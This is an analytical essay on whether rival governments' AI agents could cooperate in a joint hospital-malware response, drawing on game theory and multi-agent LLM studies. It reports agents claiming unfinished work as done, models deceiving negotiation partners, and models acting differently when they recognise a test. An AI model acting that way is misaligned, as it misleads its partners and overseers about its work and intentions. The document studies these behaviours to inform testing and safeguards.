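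The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise the success rate, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's changes would not be there. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered.

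This matters for rival states because they would probably insist on the same separation. Keeping each side's equipment apart made Cospas-Sarsat and the Gulf of Aden patrols acceptable, but it would also prevent A's agents from checking what B's agents report. The hospital case is easier because hospital networks are mostly separate, whereas Khatua and colleagues chose features whose code overlapped, and because both models now have much stronger successors. But however good the models are, an agent still can't check its partner's promises.

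Successful pairs had a habit of sharing a plan in the first turn. When an agent did this, edits clashed in 29.4% of cases, against 51.5% otherwise. Better-organised agents may simply be more likely both to plan early and to avoid clashes, but a rule that every agent states its plan before touching a network would take almost no effort.

There is less evidence on agents that haven't worked together before and have different interests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents for negotiations and other social dilemmas. In one scenario, two villages had to form an alliance against raiders. The agents interacted with unfamiliar partners, sometimes in the minority ("visitors") and sometimes in the majority ("residents"). The average score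 was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so the contest compared ways of instructing a model, and its results are weak evidence of what models can do today. Its use of hidden test scenarios is still relevant. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, and two governments that knew the exact exercise in advance could likewise overestimate their agents.

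### A game with the hospital's numbers

The experiment closest to the hospital case is in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026), where language models played a collective-risk game that earlier researchers introduced to study group decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a lottery wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

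An equal share is 20 units, or two per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. Meeting the target is therefore worthwhile if

20 > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.5

Whatever the group does, a player who pays less than the others ends up with more than they do, unless they all lose everything in the lottery. So each player has a reason to hold back, as a government might hold back its agents.

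Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with four models from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20) and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In 550 games, six copies of one model played together at risk levels from 0 to 100%. Another 900 games repeated this setup with different wording, different settings or added questions. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, and in 1,500, two different models played in the same game.

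Four of the five models paid about an equal share when playing with copies of themselves at every risk above zero, including risks too low to justify paying. Four of the five paid even when there was no risk and the money achieved nothing. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules met the target in half their games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk. The models seemed to cooperate more by default than in response to the risk.

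Qwen, by contrast, usually contributed two units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. With five scripted partners that always contributed two, it missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by two units. The table below shows the number of games in which each American model met the target, alone and with Qwen, totaled across the 10%, 50% and 90% risk levels.

| Model | Six copies | Five seats, one Qwen | Three seats, three Qwen |
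|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Gemini never failed when it played only with its own copies, but it failed in most games when just one player was a different model. In the last round, when the pool stood at 108 and two units from every player would just meet the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of its decisions, and Gemini did so in 0.1%. Huynh and colleagues calculated that if Qwen had contributed two units instead of nothing in the last round, and all else had stayed the same, 298 of the 323 failed games with a Qwen player would have succeeded.

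Claude and Grok coped because they tended to contribute more than their share, which gave their pools some slack. Grok often contributed nearly everything it had. That saved the group but left Grok worse off than its partners, since GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players. A government that worries about relative gains would not want its own agent to contribute as Grok did.

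The failures in the table came from mismatched habits, with no sign of hostility between American and Chinese AI. The researchers gave the models no national role, and the players had no names and could not send messages. Qwen also failed in all 60 of the comparable games with its own copies, so it was not singling out foreign models. Groups of Claude and GPT, which are both American, missed the target in 40 of 150 games. The table also does not rank American AI against Chinese AI, because it covers only small or fast production models. The game had no way to reward a reliable partner, and adding one might have changed the result.

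Qwen's behavior also depended on how its instructions were worded. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, its average payment rose from 18.4 units to 34.7 and its groups met the target. When they reworded the rules neutrally and told it that only its own payoff mattered, it paid 8.2. In a joint operation, each government would write its own agent's instructions, so a change in one government's wording could suddenly change how its agent works with the other side.

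Governments will have to watch how the agents act, because asking them would not reveal the problem either. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified correctly whether paying money or keeping it was worth more at a given risk, but they went on paying the same amount.

### The cost of a partner who stops

The outbreak has the same numbers as the game, and its normal pace of two networks an hour matches the equal share. Suppose B's three agents stop without warning and the two sides exchange progress reports once an hour. A's agents keep to the normal pace for that hour, because they have not yet received the report showing that B's agents have stopped. They then double their pace to four networks an hour, which is their maximum.

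| B stops at the start of | Cleared before | Cleared in that hour | Cleared afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0 | 6 | 108 | 114 |
| Hour 5 | 48 | 6 | 60 | 114 |
| Hour 10 | 108 | 6 | 0 | 114 |

The total is 114 no matter when B stops. Three agents at double pace clear 12 networks an hour, the same as six agents at the normal pace, so they can keep to the schedule but can't make up the six networks lost before they noticed that B had stopped. Those six have to come from a reserve of networks cleared ahead of schedule before anything goes wrong.

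Building the reserve takes little extra work. If A's agents work at double pace for the first hour only, the two sides clear 18 networks in that hour instead of 12. If B keeps its word, the job ends half an hour early and A has used 63 units instead of 60. If B stops at any point, even in the first hour, A can still reach 120, although in the worst case this takes every unit it has. Claude's and Grok's extra payments protected their groups in the same way, but any payment beyond 120 in the game was lost, whereas here A mostly does the same work earlier.

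The size of the reserve depends on how quickly A finds out:

reserve = agents that stop × pace × reporting delay = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6

With a report every 15 minutes, the loss would be one and a half networks, so a reserve of two would be enough, while with a report every two hours the loss would be 12 networks. Frequent reports can therefore replace a large reserve, and are probably easier for a rival to accept.

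The calculation leaves out reinfection, which would make an early stop worse than a late one. It also assumes that A's agents may work on B's networks, which the draft mandate forbids. If each side's agents stay on their own networks, any hospitals B has not cleaned when it quits will remain infected, however fast A works. Governments therefore have to choose between keeping a rival's agents out and being able to replace a rival who quits. If they keep the agents out, the best protection is for both sides to begin with the networks most likely to spread the malware across the border, so that a partner who leaves late leaves the least dangerous ones behind.

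### A joint test plan

The two governments could test for all this in a simulated copy of the 120 networks, with no real patients or log-ins. Simple games like the one above are a sensible first stage because they are cheap, and if a pair of agents fails, the governments can have the agents changed before paying for the full simulation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models which put more effort into coordination games also produced more accurate reports when working in teams on scientific analysis.

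The full test would vary three things.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Agents from A and B | 6 and 0, 5 and 1, 4 and 2, 3 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, 0 and 6 |
| Stakes | Booking systems down, wards without computers, lives at immediate risk |
| Conduct of one side | Normal, stops without warning, sends wrong data |

This makes 63 combinations (in the unmixed teams, some of the copies play the bad partner). Running each one 30 times makes 1,890 runs, less than half the number of games that Huynh and colleagues played. But an agent team that fails one time in ten would still get through 30 runs without a failure about 4% of the time. To be similarly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. They could reserve this longer test for the three-and-three team they plan to use.

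The test should cover every mix of the two states' agents, because the mix may change during the operation. If a team starts with three agents from each state and two of B's crash, the operation continues with three of A's and one of B's, and results for the original team may not apply. In tests that mixed Claude and Qwen players, for example, the group succeeded in 7 of 30 games with one Claude player and in all 30 with five.

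Tests should vary the stakes to show whether an agent can tell a nuisance from a disaster. An agent that works equally hard on both will use capacity that its government wanted to keep. Tests should also vary the length of the operation. Qwen's decision to stop in the last round depended on the round number rather than the state of the pool, and a test that always ended after ten hours could miss an agent that quits after eleven.

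The testers should choose at random the hour when one partner stops, and tell neither side's agents in advance. The remaining agents pass if they notice the silence at the next report, speed up, alert the named officials and finish the list. They fail if they carry on at the old pace or treat the silence as an attack.

Both sides should test the model versions and exact instructions they intend to use, and test again after any change, though some models behave differently when they recognise a test. They should score the team on how many networks it clears, rather than each agent on how much capacity it has left. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever model in their own group earned more. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. So if two governments each pick the agent that gives away the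 least, their team could fail.

The case with the least evidence is a partner that sends wrong data. The closest evidence comes from CooperBench, where agents reported missing work as finished, though no one had told them to. In the joint test, B's agents might report 60 networks as clean when six are still infected, and in other runs A's agents would send B similar false reports. The receiving agents should find the false reports by scanning a sample, if the mandate allows it, or by noticing new infections that could only have come from a network on the clean list. They should then stop relying on unchecked reports, tell the officials and keep clearing their own networks. Because they cannot know whether the error was a fault or a lie, the test should include both, with identical messages, to check that they do not act as if they knew.

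## Giving each side a reason to keep cooperating

Two agents can pass every joint test and still stop working together if one government gains by holding its agents back. Game theorists have studied several ways to remove that gain, and five could apply to a joint crisis operation: repetition, reputation, a mediator, a contract with payments, and programs that can read each other's code. No court has authority over rival states, so each of the five raises the question of who would enforce it.

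### Repetition and the value of the next round

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can see each other's past moves. Nobody has to enforce cooperation, because a player that defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. But the players must be able to recognise a defection and must not know which round will be the last.

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation: each player cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects for good. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player that defects alone gets 3. Let *δ* be the chance that another round follows the present one. A player that always cooperates can expect

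2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)

A player that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains a player one point now but loses one point in every later round, so the players need to expect at least one later round on average.

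### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

Rival governments may also care about relative gains. Suppose the payoffs above measure only what each side gets for itself, and each government subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own. With *k* = 0.5, a government would give up one unit to deny its rival two.

Mutual cooperation is now worth 2 − 2*k* to each side, and mutual defection 1 − *k*. Defecting alone is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. So defecting gains 1 + 2*k* at once, and retaliation costs only 1 − *k* per round. A larger *k* makes defection more tempting and the punishment milder. The condition for cooperation becomes

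*δ* ≥ (1 + 2*k*)/(2 + *k*)

| *k* | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Lowest *δ* for cooperation | Rounds the players must expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No number is enough |

At *k* = 1, neither side gains anything by cooperating, because each subtracts an amount equal to what it has won. Neither would lose anything if cooperation ended, so no threat can sustain it.

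Concern about relative gains can also undermine cooperation in an easier game. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays each side 4, mutual defection pays each side 2, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If each side counts only its own payoff, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, since 4 is more than 3. If each side also subtracts *k* times the other's payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 4 − 4*k*, while lone defection is still worth 3. Once *k* exceeds 0.25, defecting is the better reply and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could have this problem even if they agree that an outbreak harms them both.

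### Why a one-off crisis is hard

If an emergency happens only once, *δ* is zero and the threat of retaliation can't deter defection. Dividing the operation into ten hourly rounds doesn't help in theory, because both sides know which hour is the last. Neither can punish a defection in hour ten, so both expect one. Cooperating in hour nine can't prevent it, so both expect defection then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. Real players often cooperate for longer than this theory predicts, but Qwen partly fits it, since it tends to pay in the first nine rounds and skip the tenth.

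The governments can lengthen the game by treating this outbreak as one of a series. Whether they keep cooperating then depends on the chance that cooperation gets another round. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another shared emergency, an 80% chance that the two governments are still willing to work together when it comes, and a 90% chance that neither has mistaken a crash for a betrayal in the meantime. The chance of another round is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. That is high enough to sustain cooperation if neither side cares about relative gains, but too low at *k* = 0.25.

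The states could also tie the operation to something they already do together, such as trade, so that a side that quits has more to lose. But an outbreak response tied to a tariff deal, for example, could end if the deal collapses.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Reputation gives players a reason to keep cooperating even when they change partners after each round, because each can look up how its new partner has behaved. If a state abandoned one joint operation, others might refuse to join it in the next.

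Third countries are the enforcers here, and they have to withhold their help even when giving it would suit them. They also have to agree on what happened. If B's agents stop in the fifth hour, B will probably say that they crashed, and B's allies may accept this. Few states have agents good enough for such work, so a state with a bad record could still be the only partner available.

A mediator is a third party that can make decisions for the players, following a plan published in advance. In the outbreak, the mediator might send in all six agents if both governments delegate, but keep a government's agents at home if it delegates alone. Neither side can then exploit the other by holding back. The governments either both cooperate or both defect, so delegating is safe for any government with *k* below 1, even in a one-time crisis.

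The mediator must be able to start and stop both states' agents, which the governments may not accept. In the older joint operations, no rival took command of another's equipment. The governments might accept a smaller role, in which each deposits the log-ins its agents need with a neutral country, which releases both sets or neither. If the neutral country released them in hourly instalments, a government that recalled its agents halfway would also stop the other side's agents. This would protect each side if the other quit, but it would leave some hospitals uncleaned.

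A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose a side that defects alone owes the other *t* units. If the partner cooperates, defecting now pays 3 − *t* against 2 for cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating pays *t* against 1 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases once *t* is more than 1. With relative gains, the payment has to satisfy

*t* > (1 + 2*k*)/(1 + *k*)

The payment is 1.33 at *k* = 0.5 and stays at or below 1.5 up to *k* = 1. It rises so little because a government that resents its rival's gains dislikes both losing the money and seeing its rival receive it. Concern about relative gains therefore weakens a contract much less than it weakens cooperation that relies on repeated interaction, provided that someone can collect the payment.

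A government that has just walked out of an operation is unlikely to pay voluntarily, so it has to hand over the money beforehand. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement in January 1981. Nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which could release the money only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Two governments could each place a deposit with a neutral bank before an outbreak response. But the bank would need to know whether B's agents had done their work, which is harder to confirm than the hostages' departure. The bank could enforce a rule against missing reports much more easily than one against false reports.

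### Six models under four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *CoopEval* that repetition, mediators, contracts and a detailed form of reputation can all support cooperation between selfish players. Repetition and reputation do so only if the chance of another round is high enough. Mutual defection also remains a stable outcome under all four mechanisms, so none of them guarantees cooperation.

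They then tested how language models use these mechanisms, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a price-cutting game called the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game about investing money and sharing the returns. Every model played with every other, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. For mediators and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

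In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced those with lower payoffs.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | Not measured |
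| Reputation (earlier partners' records too) | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators worked best, but they are also the two mechanisms that need an outside enforcer. In the experiment, the software carried out the winning proposal, so no model could refuse to pay or take back a decision it had delegated. Repetition recovered more than half of the possible gain without an enforcer.

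A third player made cooperation much harder to sustain through repetition or mediation, but not through contracts. On the same scale, repetition scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma but 0.33 in the three-player public goods game, and mediation fell from 0.83 to 0.47. Contracts scored 0.84 in the first game and 0.88 in the second. If a third state joined the outbreak response, the threat of retaliation might therefore do much less to sustain cooperation.

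Contracts also divided the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A government that cares about relative gains might prefer a mediator that produces less in total but gives its rival a smaller lead.

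Reputation was a poor way to sustain cooperation, and extra information about earlier partners made it slightly less effective. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100% of the time, so a few defections could spread through the group. These results only weakly support the hope that states will behave well so that others will trust their agents.

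Selection raised cooperation under the other mechanisms, whereas in the simulation by Huynh and colleagues it lowered the success of small groups. The results probably differ because defection pays off differently in the two settings. With a good mechanism, the models that cooperate reliably also earn the most points, so two governments that each picked the highest-earning agent could end up with a pair of cooperators. This requires both governments to count only their own points. The models in CoopEval almost never gave beating the other player as a reason for a decision, so their scores apply to players with *k* close to zero.

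### What the instructions ask for

The defections in CoopEval seem to contradict the results of the collective-risk game, where most models contributed their share even when doing so achieved nothing. The instructions explain much of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues told every model in CoopEval to maximise its total points. The standard prompt in the collective-risk game set no individual goal but included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target.

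Huynh and colleagues also tested neutral wording with an added sentence saying that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. With neutral wording alone, the averages were 18.0 and 19.9, so the added sentence caused most of the drop. Grok 4.20 still paid about 37 units with the sentence added.

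The games also differ in whether cooperating can benefit the player who does it. In a single prisoner's dilemma it never does, but paying can be in a player's own interest when missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing everything. At that risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about 20 units after reading that only their own payoff mattered. However, the models did not calculate their interest precisely, since Claude and Gemini paid just as much at a 10% risk, where keeping the money was worth more on average.

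How much agents cooperate also depends on the model and on how the game is framed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the models hardly differed in their skill at coordination. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt covers several rounds and the game is not zero-sum. A government that simply orders its agent to put the national interest first moves it towards the conditions of CoopEval, and should not expect it to cooperate as much as the same model did without a stated goal.

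For repetition to encourage cooperation, each agent must also respond to its partner's moves, which language models do only weakly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five models in a repeated game followed their own previous move more closely than their partner's. Four of them were at least somewhat more likely to cooperate after their partner cooperated, but Qwen was less likely to. If an agent mostly repeats its own previous move, its partner can defect without losing much.

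A long record can also reduce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. When it could see 40, it cooperated about 30% of the time, though results varied widely between runs. Progress reports every 15 minutes would produce a record of that length in ten hours. Gemma and Llama models almost always cooperated, however long the record was. Only some models have this problem, and the states could detect it in a joint test by giving the agents a full ten hours of reports.

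### Programs that read each other's code

The last of the five mechanisms lets each side read the other's program instead of trusting a promise. Each player submits a program that makes its choice, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. If neither player can do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a very simple example, CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program is identical to it, character for character. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects if the other program contains one extra space, even if that program behaves identically.

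FairBot avoids this by looking at behaviour. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting to learn what the other will do, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
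2. If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The FairBots' own proof system can establish step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

If the proof system is sound, FairBot cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects and nobody can exploit it. FairBot does not need a second round, and relative gains with *k* below 1 do not change its choice.

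This approach has worked badly with ordinary software. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code worked so poorly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random. Proofs about FairBot work because its designers wrote it in a restricted logical language, but an opponent using a general programming language can make its code as confusing as it likes.

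Language models offer a middle option because they can read code and judge what it will probably do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs were written to play a game, and code written to deceive an intelligence agency could be harder to judge.

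Copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, then wrote programs to play against one another, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, but being able to read an opponent's code did not by itself favour honesty. In a simulation of which type would spread, either honest or deceptive agents could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while plain payoff maximisers took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

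Glass replaced the code with short strategies in plain English. Claude Opus 4.6 read two players' strategies at a time and decided whether the first would share a sum of money with the second or keep it all. Of the nine players, the most successful shared only with those that would share in return. The one that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. The rules favoured cooperation, because receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one.

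Two governments could use the same idea for a small part of their agents. Nobody can read intentions from the billions of numbers inside a language model, but each state could have a short, readable program control whether its agents may use capacity. The program could release that capacity only if the other state's program would do the same. Each side would still have to trust the other unless it had proof that the code it has read is the code that is running.

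### Training an agent to reciprocate

A government could also train its agent to cooperate only with partners that cooperate. Ordinary training tends to make agents greedy instead. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. When they rewarded each player only for its own score, the models became greedy in all three games. Rewarding the combined score produced agents that cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them.

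Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, with a method called Advantage Alignment. The method adds a term to the usual training signal, based on how the agent has recently fared with its partner. This term strengthens actions that help the partner if things have gone better than expected and actions that hurt the partner if they have gone worse, so the agent learns to return both good and bad treatment.

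In one test, two players talk and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and each player has only half of the information needed to tell which player values it more. The table shows average points per round.

| Agent | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | The greedy agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the combined score | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
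| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation and in return lost little to greedy partners. In one game, an agent punished a partner for a greedy proposal, then went back to cooperating when the partner did. This suits a joint crisis operation much better than permanent retaliation, because a crash can look like a betrayal.

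The Advantage Alignment agents also held up against an opponent trained to beat them. A learning agent learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, for example by telling it that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore take fewer coins. The same kind of training against the Advantage Alignment agents taught the opponent to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts on a different model, Olmo 3, failed. Training also uses the other player's rewards, which a rival government is unlikely to disclose. A government could avoid needing this information by training against copies of its own agent, as Piche and colleagues did, but it would then have to guess what its rival values. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) looks for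 ways for an agent to sustain cooperation and resist exploitation while learning only from its own reward.

Even a perfect training method would leave each government free to train its agent differently. Training protects a government from exploitation and may persuade a rival that it would not benefit from exploiting that government, but it does not bind the rival to anything.

### Cooperating now to win later

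An agent may also cooperate sincerely for a while to put itself in a better position to defect. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) studied this in a four-player war game. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions of a map, and the first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private and send each other troops, but nothing makes them keep their word.

The language models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations and kept about 70% of their agreements, roughly the same share as human players. Judging by their written reasoning, they sent a deceptive message in about 20% of negotiations. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, deceived more often (31%) but also kept more of its agreements (78%), so an agent with a good record of keeping agreements may still be deceptive.

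When the researchers instructed an agent to deceive where necessary, its share of deceptive negotiations rose from 21% to 83%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. An agent that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of its games. Cooperation therefore helped even in a contest with a single winner, because two players could gain at the expense of the other two. With only two players, as in the calculation for *k* = 1, cooperating would have gained them nothing. Rival states usually have others to deal with besides each other, and may have reasons to cooperate against a third party, but those reasons can disappear once that party is weak.

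Agents told to deal with only one opponent kept 77% of their agreements, up from 71%, which fits the idea that repeated dealings make partners more reliable. But only the other players could punish a betrayal, and they had no chance to do so if the betrayal won the game.

In the outbreak, cooperation is most at risk once one side has what it wanted. If the six agents work from a shared list that puts B's hospitals first, B can leave after five hours with all 60 of its networks clean, and A will have spent half the agreed effort on its rival. If the list alternates between the two countries, both sides always have about the same amount left to gain, and leaving early gives either one a small lead at most.

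## How agents treat a foreign or hostile counterpart

These incentives depend on an agent responding to its partner's actions, but the agent may also respond to its partner's identity. This partiality can come from how the partner is labeled, how a developer trained the agent, or what national role a government assigns to the agent.

In the hospital case, suppose one of B's agents warns that malware is reaching it from network 73, which A's agents have marked as clean. The agent that receives the warning should scan the network again. If it scans when the warning is labeled as coming from another of A's agents, but not when the same warning is labeled as coming from B, the label caused the difference. If one company's model scans the network and another company's doesn't, with the same label and instructions, the difference comes from the models, probably from their training. If a model scans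 when its instructions describe it as a hospital technician, but not when they describe it as a representative of state A, the role caused the difference.

In a real operation, an observer would see only that nobody had scanned network 73, not why. The cause matters because a government can change a label or an instruction in minutes, but may need a different model if the problem comes from training.

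### What a label does

In psychology, a person's in-group is the group they belong to, and an out-group is any other group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether language models also trust their in-group more. They gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, questions with one correct answer, from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Each model also saw that seven other participants had all chosen the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model gave up its own answer for theirs.

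| Who agreed on the wrong answer | How often the models followed them |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| In-group (average of three kinds of label) | 16.7% |
| Out-group (average of three kinds of label) | 7.6% |
| Out-group of humans | 11.8% |
| Out-group of GPT models | 6.9% |
| Out-group with a different colour | 4.2% |

The arbitrary colour label had the largest effect. The prompt said only that the model was in Group Blue and that the others were in Group Blue or Group Green. The result for human out-groups was close enough to 13.3% that the difference could be due to chance.

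Distrust of outsiders made the models more accurate here, because the majority was always wrong. But the models had not checked anything, so they might discount a correct warning just as readily. In another version, when one out-group participant gave the right answer and the in-group majority gave the wrong one, the models followed their in-group 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% without the dissenter. In a 1951 experiment with people, by contrast, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If A's agents wrongly agree that network 73 is clean, a correct warning from B could make them hold on to the mistake.

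When the models reasoned step by step, most of these effects became too small to distinguish from chance, though a small effect of colour remained. Agents in a real outbreak would probably reason before acting, at least about important decisions. The risk is greater if a government saves time or money by using a small, fast model to sort incoming messages.

The name of a real country carries more associations than a colour. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two international policies from 0 to 100, and varied only the government named as a supporter. One policy would create a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents, which is close to what the hospitals need, and the other would create one for customs forms. Each model rated each version ten times without an explanation and ten times with a short one. The table gives the average for both policies.

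| Model | US support | Chinese support | US support, explained | Chinese support, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Claude rated the cyber platform about 27 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and the customs platform 8 points lower. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, treated the two countries alike until it had to explain its ratings. In their explanations, the models tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a risk to data security.

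Explaining reduced Gemini's bias but created one in DeepSeek, so it does not reliably remove bias. Reasoning may have helped more in the conformity experiment because those questions had right answers. Whether network 73 is infected also has a right answer, but whether to lend B a scarce tool does not.

Some suspicion of a rival is reasonable, and a government may want its agent to have it. Chupilkin is concerned that a model can apply such suspicion without being asked to, and without disclosing how much weight it carries.

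### Close and distant partners

A partner can also seem close or distant without belonging to a named group. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in an invented economy. Each model earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 per round for upkeep. If its balance fell below zero, the environment shut it down.

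The model under test chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to a partner. The prompt described the partner as anything from the model's own continuation to a system with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and a different history.

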